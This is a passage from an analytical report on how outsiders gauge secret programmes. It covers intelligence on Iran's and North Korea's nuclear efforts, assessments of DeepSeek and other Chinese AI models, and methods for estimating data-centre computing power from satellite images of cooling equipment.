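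By June 2026 the IAEA could provide no information on the stockpile's "current size, composition or whereabouts". Inspectors call this losing "continuity of knowledge" (Al-Monitor, 2026). They normally keep an unbroken record of a country's material through visits, cameras and seals. Once the record breaks, they have to rebuild it, partly from what the government they are checking tells them. The agency had to rely on commercial satellite images. Early in 2026 it saw regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, but could not tell from the images what the vehicles were carrying.

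The attacks damaged Iran's known plants and ended the best source of information about its uranium. Iraq hid its nuclear programme after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, but at the time it had only a small stock of highly enriched reactor fuel, which the IAEA continued to monitor.

### A second war and a new leader

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed Ali Khamenei. Trump told congressional leaders that Iran would otherwise have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks. The available evidence suggests otherwise. Grossi said on 3 March that the IAEA had no evidence of Iran building a bomb. Gabbard wrote in testimony later that month that the enrichment programme had been destroyed and that Iran had made no effort to rebuild it, according to *Gabbard Says Iran Did Not Rebuild Nuclear Program After 2025 Strikes* (Hall and Schneid, 2026).

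Trump's figure resembles earlier estimates of breakout time, such as Milley's, but those applied only if Iran's enrichment plants were working, and they excluded the time needed to build the weapon. Gabbard left out the passage about rebuilding when she read her statement aloud, explaining that time was short. When a senator asked whether the agencies had judged the threat imminent, she replied that only the president could determine that. Intelligence agencies do usually leave such decisions to politicians, but whether Iran was two weeks from a bomb was a factual question, and she had largely answered it in her written testimony.

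In June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum in which Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire nuclear weapons. The IAEA expected its inspections to resume, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Within weeks each side accused the other of breaking the agreement, and Trump was considering a larger military campaign.

After two decades of trying to establish what Ali Khamenei wanted, the agencies also had to start again with his son and successor, Mojtaba. In July 2026 officials told The New York Times that Mojtaba Khamenei was much more interested in nuclear weapons than his father had been and wanted a warhead for a long-range missile. But most of the evidence was from before the war. He had been wounded in the attack that killed his father, had not appeared in public since, and was communicating little even with other Iranian officials.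 Views he expressed when he had no power to order a bomb are a weak guide to what he would do as leader after two wars. The attacks may have hardened his views, because Iranian officials who argued that only a bomb would prevent further attacks now had a stronger case.

The physical evidence was just as ambiguous. The same American assessments found no move to restart enrichment or weapons development, but they did find that Iran had taken centrifuges to Pickaxe Mountain, a fortified underground site near Natanz. Ynet reports that Israel had tracked the transfer. Some American officials thought Iran was trying to protect the equipment from bombing, but it would have moved the centrifuges in much the same way if it were preparing a secret plant. By September, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026), Trump had repeatedly threatened to strike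 the site.

Since the second war began, inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel of little use for a bomb. In November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss wider inspections while Trump was threatening its nuclear sites. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme and asked for assurances that nobody would misuse what inspectors learned, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" on 19 November. A government hiding a weapons programme would keep inspectors out, but so might one that feared their findings would help its enemies choose targets.

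## North Korea, 1993–2026: warning without action

Iraq and Libya never finished a bomb, and Iran had tested none by November 2026. North Korea tested its first on 9 October 2006, twenty-two years after the CIA warned that a reactor under construction there could make plutonium for weapons. American agencies followed that reactor closely but had much more trouble finding North Korea's uranium plants, and its missiles surprised them in 2017. Even when the intelligence was good, the United States found little it was willing to do in response.

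### One or two bombs

In April 1984 the CIA warned about a reactor at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang. For the next seven years the intelligence agencies avoided saying what it was for. Froscher (2019) explains why in *North Korea's Nuclear Program*, drawing on declassified papers and a career as a CIA analyst. In 1986 the CIA thought North Korea was unlikely to put a mainly military reactor at a known research centre. It also thought the country was unlikely to open such a reactor to inspectors, which North Korea had promised to do by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

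The technical evidence could not settle whether North Korea's Yongbyon reactor was meant for weapons. Analysts took signs of a reprocessing plant, which chemically separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, as evidence of a weapons program. But Yongbyon's fuel had a magnesium alloy casing that corrodes in storage ponds, so North Korea would have had to reprocess it even if it did not want weapons. The reactor also resembled Calder Hall, which Britain had built to make both plutonium and electricity.

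By the end of 1991 the agencies were treating a weapons programme as a fact. The declassified papers do not show what changed their minds. Froscher suspects that the discoveries in Iraq that year had some influence, because analysts did not want to underestimate another country.

International inspectors first visited Yongbyon in May 1992. North Korea told them it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, but their samples contradicted this. One isotope of plutonium slowly decays into americium, so the proportion of americium in a sample shows roughly when someone separated the plutonium, and these samples pointed to several dates. The samples did not show how much plutonium North Korea had made, so American analysts based their estimates on a 70-day shutdown of the reactor in 1989, when they believed North Korea had secretly removed fuel. They did not know how many fuel rods had come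 out. NRDC's *NDRC Nuclear Notebook* gives the State Department's estimate as 6 to 8 kilograms and the CIA's as 8 to 9, while South Korean, Japanese and Russian estimates ran as high as 24.

In November 1993 a National Intelligence Estimate gave a "better than even" chance that North Korea already had one or two nuclear weapons. Four other agencies backed the CIA's view and the State Department did not, according to The Independent's *N Korea has nuclear bombs, CIA alleges*. Three officials who worked on the crisis later dismissed the estimate as "precision without accuracy", since nobody could know. Their criticism was fair, because the agencies had good evidence that North Korea had undeclared plutonium, but not that it had built a bomb. The distinction remained blurred for a decade. According to the Arms Control Association, the Defense Intelligence Agency believed North Korea had one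 or possibly two finished weapons, whereas the CIA reported in January 2003 only that it had enough plutonium to make them.

### The strike that Clinton did not order

In March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty rather than let inspectors visit two suspected waste sites that could have shown how much plutonium it had made. It suspended its withdrawal in June, but in spring 1994 it began unloading used fuel from its reactor. The fuel contained enough plutonium for four or five bombs.

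This time the United States knew exactly where the material was. William Perry, the defence secretary, had the Pentagon prepare a plan to destroy the Yongbyon site with precision weapons. The planners were confident that the strike would work, but also fairly sure that it would start a war. Seoul is within range of North Korean artillery, and American commanders estimated that a war would kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops in its first 90 days. Israel had faced no comparable threat when it bombed Osirak.

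Poor intelligence was another reason for restraint. Pentagon officials had already said they did not know where North Korea kept its separated plutonium or any bomb it had built, according to Deseret News' *Dilemma deepens over N. Korea's nuclear status* (1993). A raid on Yongbyon could have prevented four or five future bombs, but it would have left North Korea with the one or two it might already have.

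President Clinton tried sanctions first. On 16 June his advisers were discussing how many more troops to send to South Korea when former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang to say that Kim Il Sung would freeze the programme. In October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea shut down its Yongbyon plants in return for fuel oil and two power reactors less suited to making bombs.

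Holding back was not obviously a mistake. Inspectors watched the idle reactor for eight years, while the Pentagon estimated that the 2025 strikes on Iran delayed its nuclear program by two years at most. North Korea also abandoned two much larger reactors, which one of its officials was calling "ruined concrete structures and iron scrap" by 2010.

### Looking for a hidden plant

Once inspectors were at Yongbyon, American intelligence agencies began looking for secret sites elsewhere. The Defense Intelligence Agency had told Congress that North Korea would continue its weapons programme whatever agreements it signed. In 1998 the agency judged that tunnels at Kumchang-ri were a replacement for Yongbyon. The United States agreed to give 400,000 tons of food aid in return for a visit. In May 1999 its inspectors found no reactor or reprocessing plant and concluded that the site was unsuitable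 for either. Froscher thinks the agency's earlier conviction probably shaped how it read the evidence.

The agency correctly predicted that North Korea would cheat but was wrong about the method. During the 1990s North Korea had obtained centrifuge technology from the Khan network, which also supplied Libya. In November 2002 the CIA told Congress that North Korea had begun seeking large quantities of centrifuge materials in 2001. The CIA also said North Korea was building a plant that could make enough uranium for two or more weapons a year as soon as mid-decade.

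In October 2002, the American diplomat James Kelly visited Pyongyang and accused North Korea of running a uranium enrichment programme, without presenting specific evidence. His hosts denied it, but the next day a senior official admitted it in ambiguous terms. The United States and its partners then stopped the oil shipments to North Korea. North Korea restarted its nuclear facilities at Yongbyon, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, and by the end of June had extracted the plutonium that Clinton had considered bombing.

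The Agreed Framework was already faltering, since Congress disliked paying for the oil and the promised reactors were years late. Even so, the United States gave up a freeze that inspectors could verify because of an enrichment plant that it could not find. In February 2007 Joseph DeTrani, the intelligence official responsible for North Korea, told senators that the agencies still had high confidence that North Korea had tried to acquire an enrichment programme, but only moderate confidence that the programme still existed. After Iraq, this drop in confidence looked to many critics like an admission that the original charge had been exaggerated.

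In September 2009 North Korea announced that its uranium enrichment experiments had succeeded. An official later told Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, that "no one believed us", according to Hecker's slides for *Return trip to North Korea* (2010). On 12 November 2010 Hecker's hosts took him to a building at Yongbyon's fuel plant. The Arms Control Association's *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant* reports that he had expected a "couple of dozen" centrifuges. He saw two long halls full of them through the windows of a modern control room, and the chief engineer put the total at 2,000.

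Hecker had been inside the same building in February 2008, when it held equipment for making reactor fuel. The North Koreans said they had begun converting the building in April 2009, the month they expelled the inspectors. Hecker could not confirm that the centrifuges were running (*A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*, 2010). If they performed as claimed, they could do 8,000 units of enrichment work a year, enough for about 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or between one and two bombs by the IAEA's benchmark.

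The visit largely confirmed the CIA's judgement that a programme existed, but not its timing. Nobody has shown publicly that a large plant was working by the mid-2000s, though one may well have been. Iran took about 20 years to get cascades of that size working, while North Korea filled the hall at Yongbyon in eighteen months, so it had probably practised somewhere else first. Outside analysts later dated the main building at Kangson, an enrichment site near Pyongyang, to the early 2000s.

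If Kangson was operating by then, the agencies lowered their confidence while the programme was growing. They were right to admit that their evidence was thin, but failing to find a plant was weak evidence that none existed, as it had been in Iraq before 1991.

### What satellites miss

A reactor is hard to hide because it gives off so much heat. The one at Yongbyon produces about 25 megawatts, which has to go into the air or the river, and satellites can see the steam or warm water. Reprocessing also uses a lot of steam. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea’s Yongbyon Site* (2025) tracked a reprocessing campaign partly by its steam and estimated that it yielded 4 to 6 kilograms of plutonium.

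A centrifuge hall produces hardly any such signature. The hall that Hecker saw would have drawn less than 200 kilowatts on average, even if it used 200 kilowatt-hours for each unit of enrichment work, several times what a modern commercial plant uses. The reactor produces more than a hundred times that much power as heat. A large AI data centre is more like the reactor, since it can use hundreds of megawatts.

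The hall was about 100 metres long, and its builders had reused an existing structure, so satellite images showed no new foundations. Hecker wrote that it had gone "undetected in the middle of" a site that foreigners had watched for decades, and that a second plant elsewhere would be just as hard to find. American agencies may have known more than they said. But Arms Control Wonk's *North Korea’s Mixed Messages* (2010) argues that North Korea put the plant at Yongbyon to exhibit it, and a government that wanted to keep a plant secret would have chosen a less well-known site.

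The purpose of a tunnel is even harder to determine, as Kumchang-ri showed. An informant could reveal it, but the United States has had few informants in North Korea. Donald Gregg, a CIA station chief and later US ambassador in Seoul, was referring to the failure to recruit spies when he called North Korea the "longest running intelligence failure" in the history of American espionage.

### Missiles ahead of schedule

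Missile tests are much easier to observe than centrifuges, because satellites detect the heat of a launch and radars track the flight. When Donald Trump took office in January 2017, American agencies expected North Korea to need until about 2020, and perhaps until 2022, to field a missile that could carry a nuclear warhead to the American mainland. North Korea launched three long-range missiles in 2017.

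| Date in 2017 | Missile | Highest point | Estimated range on a normal path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 July | Hwasong-14 | 2,800 km | At least 6,700 km, enough to reach Alaska |
| 28 July | Hwasong-14 | 3,700 km | About 10,000 km, enough for much of the mainland |
| 29 November | Hwasong-15 | 4,500 km | About 13,000 km, enough for the whole mainland |

North Korea fired all three missiles almost straight up, and they came down in the sea near Japan. Analysts worked out from the height each reached how far it could have flown on a flatter path. But range also depends on the weight of the warhead, and nobody outside the country knew what the test missiles were carrying.

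In late July the Defense Intelligence Agency brought its own forecast forward by two years, to 2018. The previous forecast of 2020 had been reasonable given what analysts had seen, but they had extrapolated from the failures of a design that North Korea was about to abandon. In 2016 North Korea tested a shorter-range missile, the Musudan, eight times, and only one flight clearly succeeded. It then switched to a different and much better engine, which it tested on the ground in March 2017 and flew successfully in May.

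American officials replied that they had been warning of the trend for years and had misjudged only the pace. The record supports them on the trend. In 2001 most agencies projected that the United States would probably face a North Korean intercontinental missile before 2015, which was slightly too early. They could also argue that they had forecast a dependable weapon, and the 2017 flights did not prove that a warhead would survive re-entry. But a government deciding when to act needs to know the pace as much as the trend, and the agencies' forecast was least accurate in the final months, when North Korea was moving fastest. By March 2026 the missiles' range was no longer in dispute. Tulsi Gabbard told senators that North Korean missiles can reach the United States, according to The Korea Daily's *North Korea ICBM can strike U.S. mainland, intelligence chief warns* (2026).

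### Sites and warheads in 2026

Outsiders have become better at finding enrichment plants. In April 2026 the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that North Korea was building "a probable additional uranium enrichment facility" at Yongbyon. Kim Jong Un visited the plant in June, and state media published photographs. The IAEA, which has had no inspectors in the country since 2009, matched the photographs to satellite images taken during construction (The Korea Times, *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says*, 2026). The agency also saw signs that an annex at Kangson had begun operating in January.

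By late October North Korea had finished the outside of another extension, to the older Yongbyon plant. Private analysts had reported the work in September, two months before Grossi announced it at the IAEA (Zwirko, 2026, *UN watchdog voices ‘serious concern’ over upgrades at North Korean nuclear site*). North Korea is also thought to enrich uranium at Kusong, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026). New construction is easier to spot than a refitted workshop, and North Korea now publicises some of its plants, so these successes provide little evidence about whether other plants remain hidden.

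A state can locate a plant without knowing how much it produces. The IAEA thinks the new Yongbyon building could hold 28 cascades, but it could not confirm how many centrifuges are inside or how well they work, according to Financial News (2026). If each cascade had as many centrifuges as those Hecker saw, and they performed as well, the building would contain about 9,300 centrifuges and could make nearly 190 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for six or seven bombs. If the centrifuges ran only half the time, it would make enough for about three.

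This uncertainty also affects estimates of the arsenal. Euronews (2026) reported Grossi's figure from remarks in Seoul. CNA's *South Korea estimates North Korea has up to 120 nuclear warheads* (2026) gives Trump's figure and the South Korean defence minister's. The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2026) gives the estimate of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), and the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea’s Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs* cites other outside experts.

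| Estimate by | Date | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Grossi | April 2026 | "A few dozen" |
| Experts cited by the Congressional Research Service | 2026 | About 50 assembled, with material for up to 90 |
| Trump | August 2026 | 57 |
| SIPRI | January 2026 | About 60 assembled, with material for up to 90 |
| South Korea's defence minister | August 2026 | 80 to 120 |

The estimates differ partly because they count different things, since a country can have enough material for 90 warheads but have built 60. SIPRI's *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) relies mainly on what its researchers can observe of each country's forces and on how much material they believe the country has produced. Nobody outside North Korea has counted the warheads. Trump gave no public basis for his figure of 57, though it sounds the most exact.

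### When knowing was not enough

The United States mostly missed North Korea's uranium program, but it saw nearly every important step of the plutonium program in time to respond. Froscher argues that the cautious estimates of the 1980s made it easier for policymakers to ignore the problem, and that intelligence agencies should have warned them more strongly. A stronger warning might have helped then, while North Korea still depended on the Soviet Union, which had pressed it to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty at American request. But when the agencies took a firmer line in the early 1990s, policymakers mostly complained about the timing, because North Korea had just begun to cooperate with inspectors.

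The clearest failure to act came in 2003, when states hardly needed to detect anything. North Korea announced that it was restarting Yongbyon, removed the IAEA's seals and expelled the inspectors. Meanwhile, American forces were gathering to invade Iraq, whose nuclear programme had ended twelve years earlier. The reasons for not bombing Yongbyon were much the same as in 1994, and after North Korea's 2006 nuclear test, an attack also risked nuclear retaliation. Trump threatened North Korea with "fire and fury" in August 2017, then met Kim in Singapore ten months later.

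Advocates of MAIM could reply that covert sabotage is less likely than bombing to start a war. The United States seems to have tried sabotage against North Korea. Reuters reported in 2015 that American agencies had tried to attack the country's nuclear programme with a version of Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, but could not get it into the programme's isolated machines. In 2017 The New York Times described a later cyber campaign against the missile programme. The campaign may have caused some of the Musudan missile's failures, though bad engineering could also explain them, and it did not stop the long-range launches that year.

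## DeepSeek, 2025: what outsiders knew of a Chinese AI developer

Unlike the governments that hid nuclear programmes, DeepSeek published much of its work. The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer set up the company in Hangzhou in 2023. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek claimed that R1 beat OpenAI's o1 on several tests. A week later, American technology shares lost about $1 trillion in value. Gul (2026) writes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek before then, although it had been releasing models and detailed papers for more than a year.

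### What DeepSeek had already published

| Date | What DeepSeek released | What it revealed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Its first models, for coding and general use | A new developer that could train competent models |
| February 2024 | A paper on mathematical reasoning | The training method it later used for R1 |
| May 2024 | V2, with open weights | A design that was unusually cheap to run |
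| August 2024 | A paper on its computing cluster | About 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips |
| 20 November 2024 | A preview of R1 on its website | Scores close to OpenAI's o1-preview in competition mathematics |
| 26 December 2024 | V3, with open weights and a technical report | The model underneath R1, and what its training cost |

The method in the February 2024 paper has a model attempt each problem several times, then rewards the attempts that score above their average. V2 saved computing power by using only 21 billion of its 236 billion parameters for each piece of text, and V3 kept the same basic design. By December 2024, a specialist who had followed these releases could reasonably have expected a strong reasoning model from DeepSeek within months.

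DeepSeek's total stock of chips was much less clear. It trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 that had slower connections between chips and was legal to sell to China until late 2023. Shortly after R1 appeared, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the same generation. Both figures could be right, since a company need not use all its chips for one training run. Job advertisements offer further clues. The research group Epoch AI studied 1,604 postings by Chinese AI companies and found one from DeepSeek for a data centre role in Inner Mongolia.

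### What $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek's report on V3 gives the training time as 2.788 million chip-hours, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek said this excluded its earlier research and its experiments with designs, algorithms and data. The figure also excluded salaries, and the 2,048 chips used would have cost tens of millions of dollars to buy.

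Outsiders could check whether the claim was plausible. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations for each active parameter and each token, or fragment of text. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek said it had trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The main training stage took 2.664 million chip-hours, so each chip must have averaged about 340 trillion operations a second. That is around 35% of an H800's peak speed at 16-bit precision, and a smaller share of its peak at the 8-bit precision that DeepSeek used for much of the work. Good engineers can achieve that rate. The weak point in this check is the number of training tokens, which nobody outside DeepSeek can count, although anyone can count the parameters in a published model.

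Many commentators compared the $5.6 million with American companies' whole budgets. Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, replied in January 2025 that one of his company's leading models had cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and that V3's cost was roughly what one would expect given the falling cost of training. Amodei was competing with DeepSeek and wanted tighter limits on chip sales to China, but his comparison was fairer because it was between two training runs.

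### Collection, interpretation or a warning nobody heard

*Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article published in The Cipher Brief in early 2025, reports that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised by DeepSeek's models, as did many leading American developers. It infers that the intelligence agencies had done some initial research but had not warned of what DeepSeek had accomplished or what it might mean for the United States. That may be right, but officials would also have been surprised if the agencies had sent a warning that nobody read or believed. Any such warning would probably be classified, and none has become public.

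The same article cites reports that some Pentagon employees used DeepSeek's chatbot as early as autumn 2024. People inside the American government therefore knew of the company before it released V3 or R1, but this isn't evidence that any analyst had assessed it. An employee trying out a chatbot would have had no particular reason to report it to anyone who briefed the president.

The markets were surprised mainly because investors had failed to interpret information that was already public. DeepSeek had published its methods, and its cost figure had been available for a month when share prices fell. Investors reacted after the chatbot became popular, although its popularity was not new evidence about how DeepSeek had trained it. Some investors had also not listened to specialists such as SemiAnalysis, which had tried to draw attention to the company in several articles.

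It is unknown whether the intelligence agencies failed in the same way. According to The Cipher Brief, most of their collectors and analysts worked on traditional security threats, and they needed burdensome approval to talk to American companies, whose engineers were best able to judge DeepSeek's papers. Both obstacles would have made interpretation harder. The article also suggests that analysts could have noticed DeepSeek's large new office or Hangzhou's generous subsidies for computing power. These signs were weaker evidence than they look in hindsight, and much weaker than the technical papers, because many unremarkable companies also had offices and subsidies.

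Observers can also easily exaggerate what the agencies missed. R1 came about four months after OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, and it did not put China ahead of the United States. An analyst could have forecast R1 accurately without foreseeing a trillion-dollar fall in share prices.

### What open weights let outsiders measure

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a foreign government can run the model on its own computers, retrain it to remove refusals, and test it for as long as it likes, including for abilities the developer did not advertise. Nuclear analysts never had this kind of access to a Soviet or North Korean warhead.

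The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, did this with DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) ran the model on rented Nvidia chips and first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, to make sure it had set the model up properly. It then used nine sets of tests in five fields. To combine the results, it borrowed a method from school examinations that estimates each model's ability, θ, and each task's difficulty, δ, together. The chance that a model solves a task is

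p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times higher. If V4 had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time. Overall, V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

V4's results varied greatly by test. It beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in all three mathematics competitions. On a private test of translating software into other programming languages, V4 scored 44%, against 60% for Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5. DeepSeek may have tuned V4 to well-known public tests, or V4 may really be better at mathematics than at long programming jobs. All the models scored 90% or more on the mathematics tests, so those tests would hardly reveal a gap between them.

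Open weights do not show what a company spent or what it is building next, and they do not necessarily show which chips it used. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) notes that DeepSeek named the chips it used to train V3 but not those it used for V4, which American officials say were smuggled.

Above all, the evidence arrives after the model is finished, which is too late for a government that wanted to stop the project, as it was with the fallout that revealed the first Soviet bomb. Companies can delay the evidence further by postponing a model's release. When Z.ai, a Beijing developer formerly called Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it held back the public release for about two weeks for security checks and limited the most sensitive hacking functions to approved users, according to KrASIA.

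A month earlier, the American and British institutes had examined Kimi K3, a model from another Beijing company, Moonshot, before its weights were released, and could run only a few of their tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the results. In 41 tasks based on real browser flaws, K3 never gained the ability to run code of its choosing on the target, while the best models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. Yet Fortune (2026) reported that one independent ranking, by Arena, had placed K3 first in the world. Arena ranks models largely by which answers users prefer, and a model can write answers that users like without being good at breaking into networks.

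### How far behind is China?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested Chinese models on hacking since 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the leading open-weight models 6 to 10 months behind the frontier through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months behind in mid-2026. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, was closer to the frontier in hacking than overall.

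| Estimate by | What it covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4, April 2026 | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI | V4, five fields | About 8 months |
| AISI | V4, short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | V4, long network attack | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, all fields | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | Leading models, June 2026 | 6% |
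| China Daily | Leading models, October 2026 | About 3% |

The Bloomberg figure comes from ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), which also gives an average gap of 10 to 15% over the previous year. The lowest figure comes from *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper. Seven weeks later, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned of a gap of up to nine months.

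These estimates can differ even if all of them are honest. A percentage gap in test scores narrows as the leading models approach full marks, even if one side is still much better at harder work. CAISI gives each field equal weight, so a single set of hacking tasks, on which it estimated V4's score from a sample, counted as much as three mathematics competitions together. The gap is also smallest just after a Chinese release and grows again whenever an American company responds. AISI matched the Chinese models with American ones released no later than February 2026, and cautions that its result does not predict whether Chinese developers can repeat the large jump that American models made that April.

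CAISI's and AISI's figures are the most trustworthy evidence of capability, since both institutes ran the models themselves and used some private tests. CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, but it chose its tests for V4 before seeing the results, and the British institute's findings are broadly similar. A lag of eight months means only that American companies had a comparable model eight months ago. It doesn't show how long China will need to match today's best American model, and it leaves out unreleased models on both sides.

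### The charge of overestimation

Before R1, some Western observers had made the opposite mistake and overestimated China. In 2021 Nicolas Chaillan, who had just resigned as the US Air Force's chief software officer, said that China had already won the AI competition. A year later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Chinese companies spent months trying to produce something similar. In 2023 Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued in Foreign Affairs that China's AI prowess was largely an illusion and that its developers depended heavily on foreign research. They had good grounds at the time, but anyone who still held that view in January 2025 would have struggled to understand R1. The American agencies erred in a similar way over Iraq, where correcting one mistake helped cause the next.

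Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that DeepSeek's V4 gives no sign of China catching up, and that the company depends on American chips and on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. If he is right about distillation, test scores overstate what Chinese companies could do by themselves, because a company that learns from a rival's finished models can follow closely without being able to take the lead. McGuire wants stricter export controls, but people who think China is catching up often want them too. Chinese sources have sometimes been just as cautious about China's progress. Caixin Global (2026) described China in January as still behind the best closed American models and at risk of falling further back.

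### What American agencies say in public

The most authoritative public American judgement is the Annual Threat Assessment of March 2026 (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026). It calls China "the most capable competitor" in AI and judges that China aims to displace the United States as world leader by 2030. Its section on AI lists China's strengths as a large pool of talent, extensive data, government money and growing foreign partnerships. The section names no Chinese company, does not estimate the gap between the two countries, and does not discuss how close anyone is to automated AI research.

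The previous year's assessment also included the 2030 date, as Dawn reported, and China's government had published a goal in 2017 of leading the world in AI by 2030. The agencies may say far more in classified reports. But a reader of the public version learns less about China's progress than from CAISI's test results, and much less than officials learned about Soviet forces from the missile estimates of 1960, even though those estimates were wrong.

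### Chinese laboratories on self-improving AI

A state that draws its red line at automated AI research needs evidence of whether Chinese companies are pursuing it. Until recently, those companies seldom said that they were. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, written in spring 2026, argues that Western analysts misread what Chinese laboratories were doing because they expected them to use Silicon Valley's vocabulary. Many Chinese scientists expected human-level AI to come from robots learning in the physical world, and described their work in those terms. The developer MiniMax said that AI was writing 80% of its new code, and a state-backed institute in Shanghai said its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Neither used the phrase "recursive self-improvement", the usual American term for AI that improves itself.

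By autumn Chinese researchers were openly discussing self-improving AI. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026) reports that in September a group from leading universities and technology companies published a five-stage plan for AI that improves without human help. In November Li (2026), in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits*, reported that Z.ai's co-founder, Tang Jie, considered self-improvement a critical path to human-level AI and thought it posed new risks for human oversight. According to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, Z.ai hopes to make its next model "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has described self-improvement as "a very plain idea". Also in November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten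 human survival, though it did not call for slowing down.

These statements are fairly good evidence of the companies' goals but weak evidence of their progress. Z.ai has an incentive to impress shareholders, since CAISI put its market value at $65 billion in July 2026, on revenue of $105 million the year before. MiniMax's 80% is also hard to interpret, because a company can have AI write most of its code while people still choose every experiment.

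## Data centres and chips: how much computing power could be hidden

DeepSeek and its Chinese competitors chose to publish a great deal about their models. A project that published nothing would still need chips and somewhere to run them, so computing power is the easiest part of a secret project for outsiders to measure. Outsiders' estimates are still rough, and they are much less accurate for small sites.

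### From cooling fans to chips

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and the cooling equipment usually stands on the roof of the data centre or beside it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to estimate computing power from a photograph of that equipment.

Analysts first have to find the site. Epoch AI's researchers mostly start from news reports, company announcements and earlier research, then look for a large building with outdoor cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electricity substation. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched pictures of the county for freshly cleared land and recognised buildings similar to those Amazon had built in Indiana.

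Next they identify the type of cooling and count the units and fans. They use the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate how much heat a unit of a given size can remove. One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. By their model, these towers can remove 210.5 megawatts (MW) of heat. The cooling-water flow given in a permit for the building converts to almost exactly the same figure.

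Some of that heat comes from lighting and power supplies, so the researchers divide by an allowance for these to get the "IT power", meaning the power available to the computers. Then they estimate the number of chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead)

The overhead factor, often about 1.74, covers the rest of the server and the network. Analysts seldom know which chips are inside, so they infer the type from the owner's recent purchases. They express the result in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100.

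Every step adds some error. Based on manufacturers' specifications, a unit's true cooling capacity could be twice or half what the model predicts. Epoch AI has found smaller errors in practice. Its estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, and were between 77% and 118% of a reference figure elsewhere. It expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. These checks make the method look slightly more accurate than it is, because the researchers had tuned the model using the same reference data. Mistaking the type of cooling can also make an estimate badly wrong. The model first gave 1,500 MW for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size, because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings, which can hold tens of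 thousands of chips, have no obvious fans outside to count.

Estimating computing power from electrical power is even less certain, because newer chips do more computing per watt. The table combines figures for the largest sites from Epoch AI's current directory with those in its *Google Omaha*.

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
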